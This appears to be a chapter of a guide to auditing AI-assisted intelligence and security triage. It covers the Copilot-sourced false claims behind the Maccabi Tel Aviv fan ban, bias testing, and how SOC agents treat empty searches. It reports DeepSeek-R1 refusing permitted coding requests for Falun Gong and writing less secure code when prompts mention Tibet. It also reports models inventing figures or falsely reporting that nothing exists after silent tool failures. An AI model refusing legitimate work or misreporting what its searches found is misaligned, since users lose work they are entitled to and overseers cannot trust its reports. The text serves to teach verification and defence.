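On 6 November 2025, the Birmingham football club Aston Villa played Maccabi Tel Aviv with the Israeli club's supporters banned from the ground. Birmingham's safety advisory group, which advises the city council on large events, had recommended the ban on 16 October, as West Midlands Police preferred. The police were worried about protests and disorder, and the deciding factor for them was their account of violence around Maccabi's match against Ajax in Amsterdam a year earlier.

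A police report to the group stated that Maccabi's last match in the UK had been against West Ham United on 9 November 2023. No such match took place. Guildford (2026), then the force's chief constable, later told Parliament's Home Affairs Committee in a letter that the force's intelligence manager had got the claim from Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant.

The force took more than a month to admit this. On 1 December 2025 Guildford told the Committee that the error came from "social media scraping", not an AI search. On 6 January he said that the force did not use AI and that the match had come from a Google search. Meanwhile, somebody in the force told the police inspectorate that the error was "an AI hallucination" from Copilot. Guildford says he learned this on 9 January, and he corrected his evidence three days later.

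The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) accepts that he did not intentionally mislead MPs, but criticises his "remarkable lack of professional curiosity". The use of Copilot was unauthorised, and the people involved did not tell him about it at first, so senior officers were defending a claim without knowing where it came from.

False claims about Amsterdam mattered more to the argument for a ban than the match did, though the match got the most attention. The Committee saw confidential evidence that some of the key Amsterdam claims also came from a Copilot query, but it does not say which ones.

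#### What the advisory group knew, and when

The dates do not support the claim, made in many accounts of the case, that a false AI report caused the ban. The sequence below draws on Guildford's letter, the Committee's report and the inspectorate's preliminary findings, which Cooke (2026) sent to the Home Secretary in *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups*. The "gold" commander in the table is responsible for overall strategy and the "silver" commander for the tactical plan.

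| Date in 2025 | Event | False or misleading material |
|---|---|---|
| 5 September | The intelligence manager searches with Copilot and emails the result to the silver commander. | The West Ham match enters the police plan. |
| 17 September | The intelligence manager briefs the first gold meeting. | The match again. |
| 7 October | Police brief the advisory group orally. | One discrepancy, about burned flags. |
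| 10 October | The gold commander writes to the group's chair. | Inaccurate claims about Amsterdam, some from an AI search. |
| 16 October | Police brief the group again, and it recommends the ban. | The briefing does not repeat the letter's inaccuracies. |
| 24 October | The group reconsiders, using a written police report. | The match, claims repeated from the letter, and new errors. |

The advisory group was first told about the West Ham match in the report of 24 October, eight days after it recommended the ban. The police had included the match in their plans much earlier, but as a statement about when Maccabi last played in the UK, which is a weak reason for a ban.

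AI may, however, have influenced the ban through the Amsterdam claims. The chair had a letter containing some of them six days before the recommendation. Cooke also notes that the inaccuracies would have been in the commanders' minds when they decided what to recommend, even though officers did not repeat them on 16 October. It is hard to say how much influence the claims had, because both Cooke and the Committee accept that the match was high-risk for other reasons.

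Even official bodies have blurred the order of these events. The OECD's *AI Hallucination in Police Report Leads to Fan Ban and Public Apology*, an AI-generated summary, blames the ban on a false report that police drafted with Copilot. The IOPC, which investigates police conduct in England and Wales, says that the briefing of 24 October "underpinned" the decision. The decision was made on 16 October, so the briefing cannot have caused it, though it may have helped to keep the ban in place. The chair had said that the group would use the briefing for "a wholly fresh consideration of the issue".

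#### Why nobody caught the errors

Cooke found that some of the material in the 24 October report had not gone through the force's intelligence unit, and that the commander responsible for intelligence did not help prepare the report. As a result, the force did not properly validate what it told the group. This was a serious failure, but sending everything through the unit might not have been enough, because the false match came from the intelligence manager.

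Cooke also concluded, and the Committee agreed, that confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes, affected the police assessment. The errors are good evidence for this. Cooke lists seven inaccurate statements about Amsterdam in the report, and all seven make the disorder or the Maccabi supporters look worse. Carelessness alone would probably have produced some errors that made them look better.

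In August 2026 the IOPC announced that it was investigating Guildford, three other officers and a member of staff. It alleges that the member of staff took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings. The investigation may not lead to disciplinary proceedings.

### The source-tracing test

Source tracing is the basic test for invented evidence. It needs no technical knowledge of AI, and it also works on human mistakes.

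1. **List each factual claim separately.** "The account ran its scheduled 02:10 job to the backup provider" contains at least three claims: the job exists, this account ran it, and the address belongs to the provider. Note where each claim came from, including any AI tool.
2. **Open the original record.** For a log entry, this means running the search again in the log database. For a football match, it means the competition's own list of results. Asking the model whether it is sure does not count, and neither does reading its summary of the source.
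3. **Check that the record exists.** If nobody can find it, treat the claim as unsupported.
4. **Check that it says what the AI claims.** Compare the names, dates and numbers, and who did what to whom.
5. **Remove whatever fails, then judge what is left.** Correct a claim if the record supports a weaker version of it.

The order matters because a vivid false claim can influence a reviewer who means to ignore it. Suppose the scheduled job in the backup case turns out not to exist. The remaining evidence, a large transfer at night from a backup account, fits a theft as well as it fits a backup, so the verdict of "benign" has lost its main support. The evidence doesn't establish that the transfer was malicious either, so the analyst should investigate further.

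Applied to the police report of 24 October, the test would have caught errors of several kinds:

| Claim in the report | What Cooke found | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Maccabi played West Ham on 9 November 2023. | There was no such match. | Step 3 |
| The Dutch police deployed 5,000 officers. | The force's own records said about 2,000, and Dutch commanders said 1,200. They had mentioned 5,000 in connection with a match in Paris. | Step 4 |
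| Maccabi supporters committed serious assaults on Muslim taxi drivers. | An official report mentioned one alleged assault on one driver. | Step 4 |
| Maccabi supporters threw members of the public into the river. | Somebody threw a Maccabi supporter into a canal, apparently members of a pro-Palestinian group. | Step 4 |

Only the first of these claims is wrong because the event never happened. A reviewer who checked only for invented events would have missed the other three, including one that reversed attacker and victim. The force had already reviewed the official Dutch reports that contradicted the last two, so checking those two would have required no new investigation.

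At a minute each, checking ENISA's 492 footnotes would take about eight hours, which is reasonable for a public report but not for an alert. An analyst with less time should start with the claims that would change the verdict if they were false. Finding one invented record is a good reason to check more of the others.

A report can have a high citation accuracy rate and still contain many bad citations. The survey *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026) mentions a system whose citations were 96% accurate. ENISA's report, which had 26 bad footnotes, would score about 95% by the same measure.

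Software can do some of the tracing. In the system that Tsegai and colleagues built, a component without a language model searches the logs and stores the results in a ledger, so a model cannot invent the stored results. The agent that challenges a proposed verdict first compares each factual claim with the ledger and records any unsupported claim as an objection. The screenshots in the university SOC gave analysts some of the same protection against invented evidence.

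### True facts that mislead

A report can pass all five steps and still mislead, because source tracing examines only what the report includes. West Midlands Police told the Committee that Dutch officers never wanted Maccabi Tel Aviv to play in Amsterdam again. The Dutch police confirmed the remark but explained that they had meant the confrontations between Maccabi supporters and local people, not just the supporters' behaviour. Without that explanation, the remark made the supporters look solely responsible.

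The police made similar choices elsewhere. They had intelligence that some people in Birmingham were calling on others to "arm themselves" before the match, yet their evidence to the advisory group concentrated on the danger from Maccabi supporters. A press release on 16 October cited the violence in Amsterdam but not the possible danger to those supporters. Cooke attributed the imbalance in the force's communications to carelessness. Correcting every false sentence in the 24 October report would have made it less alarming, but the report would still have left out the danger to Maccabi supporters.

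Omissions were common in the Google study too. Analysts complained of missing details in the AI summary in 35% of comparisons, and in 62% of those about malware. One summary described an exposed password or key but left out that there was no evidence of anyone having used it. A reader could verify every sentence in such a summary and still think the incident was more serious than it was. But analysts also often praised the AI summaries for including details that their colleagues had left out.

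A reviewer can find this kind of error only by looking at records the report does not cite, or by asking someone who might disagree with it. West Midlands Police spoke only to the Dutch police about Maccabi's supporters, although the club had played in other countries more recently. The force also consulted Birmingham's Jewish community only after recommending the ban.

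## Bias from training data

Training-data bias is systematic error caused by what a model's training data over-represents, omits or mislabels. It can lead an AI system to a wrong verdict even when the records it is given are genuine and complete. It differs from a data gap, which is missing information about the present case.

The SOC model that flagged nightly backups without having the schedule had a data gap. If it had received the schedule and still flagged the backups, because nearly every large night-time transfer in its training data was a theft, the problem would have been bias. An analyst can fill a data gap by supplying the missing record, but bias will also distort the next similar case. Because an unbiased system also makes mistakes, analysts can't identify bias from a single verdict and have to compare many.

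### How training data misleads a model

The training data may be a poor sample of the cases the model will be used on. Suppose a model learned about hacking groups mainly from reports by Western security companies, which know most about attacks on their own customers. Those reports would cover the Russian and Chinese groups that attack American and European firms in detail, but say little about groups that attack hospitals in West Africa. If an analyst asked who was behind an attack on one of those hospitals, the model would probably name a group from the reports.

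Labels can also be wrong. If a company trains a model on the alerts its analysts have closed, every attack they missed goes into the training data as an example of harmless activity, and the model learns to repeat their mistakes.

Attacks also change after a model is trained. A phishing detector that learned to look for bad spelling will miss messages that criminals now write with AI. Careless testing can hide this weakness. If developers pool malware from several years and split it at random, the detector trains on some samples that are newer than some of those it is tested on. In real use it has to recognise malware that didn't exist when it was trained, so the test score will be too high. Developers can make the test fairer by training on older samples and testing on newer ones.

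Finally, a model can learn a feature that merely accompanies attacks. If most attacks in the training data came from one range of network addresses, the model may learn to recognise the addresses rather than the attacks. It would then flag harmless traffic from that range and miss attacks from elsewhere.

*Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) checked 30 papers from leading security conferences for ten flaws. Unrepresentative samples affected 90% of the papers at least partly. In 73%, the model learned at least partly from information it would not have in practice, such as future malware. Every paper had at least three of the ten flaws. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) still recommends this list of flaws to anyone designing an experiment.

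### A shortcut in malware detection

Arp and colleagues also showed how a biased sample can make a detector look better than it is. Researchers who study malicious Android apps often draw on a collection called AndroZoo. About 80% of its apps come from Google's own store, but among the apps that at least ten antivirus programs flag, about 70% come from Chinese app stores. A researcher who ignores this will collect harmless apps mostly from one place and malicious apps mostly from another.

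The team deliberately built that data set from 10,000 harmless apps in Google's store and 1,000 malicious ones in Chinese stores. They then built a second set with the same harmless apps and 1,000 malicious ones from Google's store. They trained two existing detectors on each set. One detector caught 96.4% of the malware in the first set and 84.6% in the second, so it missed about four times as many malicious apps. The other fell from 88.3% to 73.4%. With ten harmless apps for every malicious one, the better detector's overall accuracy dropped only from 99.4% to 98.0%.

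The web address play.google.com was one of the five features that counted most towards a verdict of "harmless", so the detector had partly learned which store an app came from. This shortcut may not explain the whole drop, since malware that gets past Google's checks may be harder to spot. But the team retrained the detectors for the second set. Without retraining, a detector that had learned the shortcut might do even worse on malware from Google's store.

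### Face recognition and wrongful arrests

British police compare photos of unknown suspects with about 19 million custody photos, using an algorithm from the German company Cognitec. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes a test of the algorithm with 401 volunteers and about 180,000 custody photos. Some searches were for people whose photo was in the database, and others were for people whose photo was not, so any match was false. The threshold in the table is the similarity score a photo needs to count as a match.

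| Threshold | Correct match found | False match, white people | False match, Asian people | False match, Black people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0% | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% |

At a threshold of 0.80, the rate was 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men. The test included only 60 Black women, so their true rate could be from about 5% to 15%, but the gap is far too large to be due to chance. The real police database is about 100 times larger than the test database, which probably makes false matches more common at any threshold.

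One would expect these unequal errors if the algorithm had learned from too few Black and Asian faces, but the laboratory did not investigate their cause. The test database held equal numbers of white, Asian and Black faces, which rules out one other explanation, that the algorithm produced more false matches for Black people because it had more Black faces to choose from.

A stricter threshold removes the false matches but also some correct ones. Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, report that police forces successfully lobbied to use a system they knew was biased, after complaining that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects.

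A false facial recognition match harms the person wrongly picked from the database. In *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary*, Wilding and Booth describe how police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a software engineer in Southampton, in January 2026 after an algorithm matched him to footage of a burglar in Milton Keynes, 100 miles away. Choudhury says the suspect looked about ten years younger and had no beard. Police held him for nearly ten hours, even though he offered evidence of work meetings in Southampton that day. His photo was in the database only because of an earlier wrongful arrest.

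Thames Valley Police conceded that the arrest "may have been the result of bias within facial recognition technology", and also said that officers had based it on their own visual comparison. Both could be true. The comparison was a weaker safeguard than it sounds, because the algorithm picks out the most similar faces it can find, so an officer checking its result is comparing faces that already look alike. Still, one false match cannot show that bias was responsible, because the algorithm sometimes makes false matches for white people too.

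Officers may also not realize that a match is only a lead, not evidence. Inspectors found that some investigators did not know this, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which relays a Guardian story. In the United States, CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* reports more than a dozen wrongful arrests linked to the technology in recent years. That total does not show how many involved unequal error rates.

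### Language models and countries

Intelligence analysts may get different answers from a language model depending on which country their question names. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*, wrote 400 foreign-policy scenarios with placeholders for the countries, then asked seven models what a given country should do. In crises with only two options, three of the models recommended force more than half the time for both the United States and Britain, but no model did so for China, Russia or India. The pattern held when the researchers kept only the scenarios that applied to all five countries.

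Newer models have replaced all seven, and these scenarios have no correct answers. The pattern could still mislead an analyst who used one of these models to play both sides of a crisis. The model would portray China as more restrained than the United States, whatever the two governments would really do.

Real countries differ in their armies, allies and laws, which could justify giving them different advice. *Poli-Bias* (2026) deals with this better by giving models legally equivalent conflicts and including two kinds of control, fictional countries and real ones with no notable recent conflict. Every model treated countries in tension or at war less evenly than it treated the controls. Models often gave different arguments for the two sides even when both countries were fictional, so different arguments alone are poor evidence of bias.

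The language of a question also affects a model's answer. Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models*, collected 19,712 responses about tensions between the United States and China. All 11 models, including the American ones, leaned more towards China when the question was in Mandarin. The researchers also tested a reversed version of each statement, so that any tendency to agree with everything would cancel out.

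Bias may come from post-training, the stage in which developers turn a text predictor into an assistant, rather than from the internet text that models first learn from. In *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, Bladon and Bent (2026) compared seven models before and after post-training and found that the country bias came from post-training. Developers use data at that stage too, such as example answers and human ratings, so this is still training-data bias in a broad sense. But a buyer who asks a vendor only about the internet text will miss the data that produced this bias.

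Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues (2025) also found, in *Geopolitical biases in LLMs*, that simple instructions to be neutral had a limited effect on how models interpreted disputed historical events.

No model in these experiments had to decide which state was behind a cyberattack. The results are a good reason to test for country bias in that task, but they do not show how large it would be.

### Political terms and insecure code

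A political term can also affect work that has nothing to do with politics. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes tests by the American security company on DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025. The researchers gave the model 50 programming tasks, each in 121 versions that differed only in a phrase about who the code was for, such as "for a financial institution based in Tibet". They ran every version five times.

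When the prompt described an industrial control system based in Tibet, 27.2% of the answers had security vulnerabilities, compared with 19% without any such phrase. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, which is correct in relative terms, but the absolute difference is about eight percentage points.

The Tibet figure comes from 250 answers (50 tasks × 5 runs), 68 of which were vulnerable. If the 19% also comes from 250 answers, a gap this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time. But the researchers tried 120 phrases, and about six of those would pass the usual 5% significance test by luck. The result would be fairly convincing if they had tried only one. CrowdStrike also says that mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and the Falun Gong religious movement made code significantly less secure. This broader finding would be more persuasive if it pools many versions, but the post gives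 no figures for it.

Another language model graded the code and was right on 91% of the 85 answers that a human checked. But code written for a group in Tibet may mention Tibet, which could have biased the grader as well.

The refusals are stronger evidence. DeepSeek-R1 refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, while Western models almost always agreed. In some cases DeepSeek-R1 wrote out a detailed plan in its reasoning and then declined to answer.

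CrowdStrike does not know the cause but thinks deliberate sabotage is unlikely. It suggests that training the model to follow Chinese political rules may have given it negative associations with these words, with worse code as a side effect.

### The swap test

CrowdStrike's experiment is a large-scale swap test. Any security team can run a smaller one by changing one detail that should not matter and checking whether the verdict changes.

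1. Choose the detail, such as a country, a language or an organisation's name. Write down why it should not affect the verdict.
2. Make two versions of the case that differ only in that detail.
3. Run each version many times, starting a fresh session each time. Ask half the time whether the activity is malicious and half the time whether it is harmless, in case the model tends to agree with the question.
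4. Do the same with a control swap that nobody expects to matter, such as one invented company name for another.
5. Compare the counts.

In the backup case, an analyst could give the agent the same logs 50 times for a Canadian company and 50 times for a Kazakh one. The company's nationality has no bearing on whether its backup software made the transfer. Suppose the agent answers "malicious" 6 times for the Canadian company and 17 times for the Kazakh one. If nationality made no difference, a gap that large would arise only about 2% of the time. If the analyst then swaps one Canadian name for another as a control and gets 6 and 8, there is good reason to think nationality is affecting the verdict.

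Fewer runs would not have shown whether the agent was biased. With ten runs of each version, the same tendency might give 1 and 3 "malicious" verdicts, and chance produces a gap at least that large more than half the time. With one run of each, an agent that answered "malicious" 23% of the time for both companies would still give two different verdicts in 35% of tests. Small biases take far more runs to detect, and a gap like the one CrowdStrike reported, between 19% and 27.2%, requires about 400 runs of each version for an 80% chance of detection.

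Testing an agent with 100 runs is too much work for a single alert, but it is reasonable when a SOC buys or updates a product, or before an agency relies on a model for an important assessment. The team should also use many different alerts, because repeated runs of one alert only show how the agent treats that alert.

After a failed test, the analyst should set the agent's verdict aside and investigate the case without it, because the test does not show which verdict was right. The Canadian company's transfer could be the theft.

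A pass also proves little beyond the detail the team swapped. An agent that misses every attack in both versions will pass. If the analyst changed only the company's name, an agent that is biased against Kazakh companies but recognises them by the time zone in the logs may also pass.

### When the detail is real evidence

An agent's verdict should sometimes change when a detail such as the destination country changes. Arp and colleagues point out that a correlation that is misleading in one setting can be a valid signal in another. If the company's backup provider has data centres only in Ireland, a transfer to Brazil is more suspicious than a transfer to Ireland, so an agent that gives the two different verdicts is using relevant information.

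The same difficulty affects attribution. Russian military hackers have cut off electricity in Ukraine, so it is reasonable to suspect Russia more readily when the victim is a Ukrainian power company than when it is a Portuguese one, but not to name Russia without regard to the technical evidence.

One way to tell the difference is to calculate how much the verdict should change. Suppose the company's records show that 2 in 1,000 past transfers to Ireland were thefts, compared with 6 in 1,000 to Brazil. If nothing else differs, the odds of theft should be three times as high for Brazil. An agent that put the chance of theft at 10% for Ireland should put it at about 25% for Brazil, because the odds rise from 1:9 to 3:9. If it puts the chance at 90% instead, it has multiplied the odds by 81 and given the country far too much weight.

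Another way is to add evidence that makes the detail irrelevant. The analyst could add to both versions a message from the provider confirming that it owns the address and received the scheduled backup. The destination country should then hardly matter, and if the verdict still depends on it, bias is the most likely explanation. This works well for backups, but evidence that decisive is rare in attribution, where analysts may reasonably disagree about how much weight the country deserves.

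## Missing data and empty searches

A data gap is information about the case that the AI system did not have or did not look up. Gaps do the most harm when the verdict is benign, because an agent that finds no sign of an attack may have looked in the wrong place.

### Where the gaps come from

| Gap | Example | What could fill it |
|---|---|---|
| Logs that nobody collected or kept | The server does not record who opens a file. | Often nothing, for this case |
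| Systems not connected | The company records logins to its cloud services, but the agent can search only the office network. | A colleague with access to the cloud logs |
| Searches too narrow | The agent searches one hour of logs for an intrusion that began last week. | A wider search |
| Events after the model's training | Attackers began using a software flaw in September, and the model's training data ends in June. | A current list of known flaws |
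| Local knowledge nobody wrote down | Students on a university network routinely set up connections that look like an intruder's. | Someone who works there |

Missing log data can cause any investigation to fail, whether a human or an AI conducts it. *SherAgent* (2026) describes an investigation that traced a file to a USB drive but then failed because the logs held no information about the drive. The user may have already removed the drive.

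For *APTInvestBench*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) reconstructed real hacking campaigns from published reports, hid them among normal activity, and measured what share of the attackers' actions the available logs could prove. The share was 97.3% with every log available, 85.3% with only the logs from the computers themselves, 65.3% with limits on how long logs were kept, and 37.3% with only network logs. An agent in a company that records only network traffic could therefore search perfectly and still find no proof of most of what the attackers did.

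Agents also miss evidence that is available. In one of these cases, the computers' own logs recorded which program had created one of the attackers' files. An agent found this evidence when it had access to all the logs. When it had only the computers' logs, it queried a web-access log that was no longer available and missed the evidence in the logs it still had.

### When finding nothing is evidence

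Finding nothing supports a benign verdict only if the search would have been less likely to come up empty during an attack. The strength of the evidence is a ratio, which forensic scientists call a likelihood ratio:

probability of finding nothing if the activity is benign ÷ probability of finding nothing if it is an attack

An empty search with a ratio of 1 leaves the odds of "benign" unchanged, while one with a ratio of 10 multiplies them by ten.

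In the backup case, suppose the analyst puts the chance of theft at 5%. The agent then looks for logins to the backup account from unfamiliar addresses and finds none. If the agent can search every login record, it might find nothing 98% of the time when the transfer is harmless and 20% of the time when it is theft. Finding nothing is then 4.9 times as likely if the transfer is harmless, so the chance of theft falls to about 1%. But if the server never sent its login records to the log database, the search will find nothing either way, and the chance of theft stays at 5%. The agent could write "no suspicious logins found" in both situations.

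The ratio depends heavily on how much of the possible search area was covered. *On the likelihood of non-terrestrial artifacts in the Solar System* (2011) works through the same problem for alien probes. If a search covers a share *s* of the places where something could be, and would detect it in any of them, the chance of missing it is 1 − *s*. If the thing does not exist, the search always finds nothing, so the ratio is 1 ÷ (1 − *s*). Searching half the places gives a ratio of 2, 90% gives 10, and 99% gives 100.

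The formula assumes that whatever is being searched for is equally likely to be anywhere. Intruders who know which logs a company keeps will try to stay out of them, so an empty search for a skilled intruder is weaker evidence that none is there than the formula implies.

### Searches that fail without an error

A search can also return nothing because the database does not recognize the search term. *SilentProbe* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested commercial databases, including one of people and their jobs. Searching that database for people at the level "vp" returned 28,417 results, but the same search for "vice_president" returned zero, with no error message.

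The researchers then gave 12 language models ordinary questions whose obvious search terms the database did not recognise. In 94 runs that ended with an empty result, the models tried another term only 11 times and never found one that worked. In 41% of these runs, the model told the user that nothing existed, for example that no engineers work at American companies. In 12%, it invented a figure.

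These were not security logs, and the researchers are affiliated with the company whose service they used to access the databases. But an agent that searches for "jsmith" in logs that record the same person as "CORP\jsmith" could make the same mistake. When Li and colleagues listed the accepted terms in the machine-readable description of the search tool, failures on the worst field fell from 88 of 88 attempts to none of 89.

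Partial results are harder to notice than empty ones. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026) gives the example of a tool that returns the first 1,000 of 10,000 records and an agent that presents them as the full set. An attack in the other 9,000 would not appear in the agent's report.

Models handle a failed search much better when the tool reports the failure. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older Google model, with tools that never returned a usable answer. When the tool returned an error, the model's answers always disclosed the failure. When the tool returned "ok" with the value blanked out, the answers misled the user 45% of the time. Requiring the model to write "OK" or "FAILED" before each answer cut the overall rate of misleading answers from 14.1% to 0.9%, and a SOC could easily add the same instruction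 to its own agents.

### The ALERT-BENCH study

The most detailed evidence on how security agents treat empty searches comes from ALERT-BENCH, a test that Tsegai and colleagues built from 1,247 alerts. They replayed four days of recorded logs through a monitoring system. An agent started with one alert, chose what to search for in the surrounding records, and then closed or escalated the alert. They compared five ways of organising the investigation, all using the same model (GPT-4.1) and search tools.

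| Method | How it investigates | Attack alerts missed |
|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | Makes up to three searches, then answers | 40% |
| Self-Refine | Investigates, then criticises and revises its own verdict | 51% |
| ReAct | Makes up to five searches, choosing each after seeing the last result | 52% |
| Self-Consistency | Runs ReAct three times and takes the majority verdict | 54% |
| Chain-of-Verification (CoVe) | Investigates, then writes and answers checking questions before revising | 70% |

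The simplest method missed the fewest attacks, and CoVe, which processed more than six times as much text per alert, missed the most. The methods often missed different attacks, and only 26 of the 225 attack alerts were missed by all five. A SOC that escalated an alert whenever any method did would therefore have caught 88% of the attack alerts, but it would also have raised 143 false alarms.

#### Closing alerts after empty searches

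ReAct closed 98.6% of the attack alerts when its searches found nothing and 30.3% when at least one search returned a record. Direct-Prompt closed 80.0% and 27.6% in the same two cases. The agents closed nearly all harmless alerts either way, so finding nothing changed the closing rate for those by at most 2.8 percentage points for any method.

Closing an alert after an empty search would be sensible if empty searches were much rarer during attacks. The published counts make it possible to check. Five methods and 1,247 alerts make 6,235 investigations:

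| | Attack alerts | Harmless alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Investigations | 1,125 | 5,110 |
| Found nothing and closed the alert | 211 | 937 |
| Share | 18.8% | 18.3% |

The ratio is 18.3 ÷ 18.8, or 0.98, so an empty search provided almost no evidence. The agents were right in 937 of these 1,148 closures, or 82%. Harmless alerts made up the same share of the whole sample, so closing the same number of alerts at random would have been as accurate.

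The counts leave out investigations that found nothing but still escalated the alert. The closing rates imply that including them would put the ratio between 0.9 and 1.0. The ratio is also an average, so some individual searches may have been informative.

Empty searches explain only some of the wrongly closed alerts. The five methods wrongly closed attack alerts 602 times, and in 391 of those investigations the agent had found at least one record. In those 391, it had either found the wrong records or misread the right ones.

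#### Self-review

The two self-reviewing methods, Self-Refine and CoVe, overturned about five correct verdicts for each wrong one they fixed. Self-Refine mostly changed closures to escalations, which raised its false alarms from 8 to 65, while CoVe dismissed real attacks it had first identified, which lowered the number it caught from 121 to 67. Both methods reviewed the verdict in the same context as the original investigation. In 74 of its 95 reversals, Self-Refine retrieved no new record, so it was mostly reinterpreting evidence it had already seen. An analyst who asks an agent "are you sure?" is requesting much the same kind of review.

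#### Weaker evidence before closing

Ideally, an agent would search harder before closing an alert than before escalating it, because a closed alert may get no further review. None of the five methods did so consistently. They made about as many searches before closing as before escalating, but for four of the five, fewer of the searches before closing returned records. ReAct averaged 0.92 searches that returned records before closing and 1.24 before escalating, and CoVe averaged 1.68 and 2.55.

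Part of this difference may come from the alerts themselves. Most of the closed alerts were harmless and most of the escalated ones were attacks, and a scan of a web server leaves many records. But even if the agents were equally diligent in both cases, they did not apply the higher standard that closing an alert requires.

### How AIDA works

AIDA is the system with a separate challenger that Tsegai and colleagues built in response to these three weaknesses. It has four components, three of them language-model agents:

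1. The Strategist reads the alert and requests searches, up to five per round.
2. The Executor, which is ordinary software, runs each search and records the result in a permanent ledger, including whether the search found nothing or failed.
3. The Strategist commits to a verdict and cites the ledger entries that support it. If it has used up its searches, it has to commit on what it has.
4. The Adversary receives the verdict and the evidence, but not the Strategist's private reasoning. It can object that the evidence contradicts the verdict, or that a specific piece of information is missing.
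5. The Judge weighs the verdict and the objection against the evidence. It then closes the alert, escalates it, or orders another round and names what to look for. After three rounds it has to decide.

The Judge escalates an alert if there is concrete evidence of an attack. To close an alert, it needs positive evidence of a harmless explanation or an investigation thorough enough to justify closing. An empty search alone is not enough.

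In one case, a user's account logged in to a mail server seven times in three minutes. The Strategist was 95% confident that this was an attack, because the logins were too close together for a person to have made them. The Adversary pointed out that every login succeeded and came from the same internal address, as happens when a mail program reconnects. The Judge correctly closed the alert.

AIDA missed seven of the 225 attack alerts (3.1%). It escalated 230 alerts, more than the other methods did, but only 12 were false alarms, so most of the extra work for analysts was on real attacks. It took about 13 seconds and cost about 11 cents per alert. It made about twice as many searches before closing an alert as before escalating one.

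*SIR-Bench* (2026) estimates from SOC records that experienced analysts catch 85–90% of real attacks and correctly dismiss 70–80% of harmless alerts. Both of AIDA's figures are better, but they come from different and probably much easier alerts.

### How strong is the AIDA result?

The attack alerts in the test were unusually easy to recognise. Two detection rules for web-server errors produced 220 of them and never fired on harmless activity. A program that escalated every alert from those two rules and closed everything else would have missed five attacks and raised no false alarms, which is better than AIDA on both counts.

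That program is unfit for deployment because it relies on knowing the answers, and on a real network broken links and faulty software trigger the same errors all the time. But because it wins, the test cannot show whether AIDA can distinguish an attack from harmless activity that looks like one. AIDA did badly on the few attack alerts of other kinds. It missed all three from a scan for network services and one of the two in which the attacker gained administrator rights. Three of its seven misses, though, involved log lines that differed from harmless ones only in the time and a process number.

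The challenger and the judge do not seem to explain the low miss rate either. On a smaller set with 54 attack alerts, the Strategist alone and the full system each missed four. Adding the other two agents mainly reduced false alarms, from five to one. In the main test, the Judge overruled the Strategist 31 times, each time to undo a false alarm. It never ordered a second round, so the main test provides no evidence about that step.

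The Strategist's instructions are a more likely explanation. They include a warning that finding no related events "is not evidence the alert is benign" and a direction to escalate when the alert itself shows signs of an attacker's tool. Tsegai and colleagues did not report giving the other five methods the same warnings, so it is unclear how much of the gain the warnings alone would have produced. They also adjusted AIDA's instructions using 170 other alerts from the same four days, which probably helped.

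All five methods were compared on a single attack scenario. The logs came from an artificial company network that, according to *DeepChronos* (2026), the Austrian Institute of Technology ran in 2022. Only AIDA was also tested on a second scenario from the same collection, with 20 attacks among 337 alerts. It caught 19 and raised two false alarms. The result is encouraging because the attacks were more varied, but with only 20 of them, the true miss rate could be as high as about 25%.

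### Do newer models do better?

GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, so the 40% miss rate is a poor guide to the best current agents. Newer models are clearly better at finding evidence. In Wang and colleagues' tests on cases with full logs, GPT-6 Astra gathered enough records to prove 80.3% of the provable attacker actions, while the starting searches alone returned enough to prove 16.4%.

*LEGION* (Amouyal, Glick and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.5 on 74 kinds of attack in simulated companies. The model reached 91–96% of the conclusions expected of a competent investigator, and tripling the amount of suspicious-looking but harmless activity made almost no difference. It did much worse on attacks without a sharp anomaly. It reached 38–75% of the expected conclusions in an invoice fraud spread over weeks of ordinary-looking emails, and 52–72% when a departing employee downloaded files with a valid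 password. Even with a good model, an empty search is weak evidence that no attack like these took place.

Every case in LEGION was an attack, so it cannot be used to measure how often an agent wrongly closes one. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) reports this for another triage model. The model closed about 90% of the false alarms, but also between 21 and 31 of the 59 alerts that showed an attack.

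Knowing when to close a case seems to be a separate skill from solving it. *Not Until the Evidence Says So* (Bi, Wang and Ma, 2026) tested this on accident and vehicle-defect investigations with an established cause, after removing the evidence each conclusion depended on. Gemini 3.8 Flash still closed 93% of the cases. GPT-6 Sol closed 35%, compared with 83% when the same amount of less important evidence was removed instead. The study used only 23 cases, and the comparison between the models favours GPT-6 Sol because its own citations defined which evidence was important. Still, the gap between them is large enough that a buyer should test how a particular agent behaves when records are missing.

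Training can help a model learn when to leave a case open. Bi and colleagues trained a small model on examples of investigations, and it correctly left open 93.5% of the cases whose official finding was "cause undetermined". When they removed unresolved cases from the training examples, it never left a case open. A vendor that trains an agent only on solved incidents may get the same result.

### The coverage check

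An analyst can check any verdict that relies on finding nothing by asking three questions.

1. **Which records should exist?** List the traces that this kind of attack would leave and the logs that would hold them. A stolen password should show up in login records, and copied files in file-access or network records.
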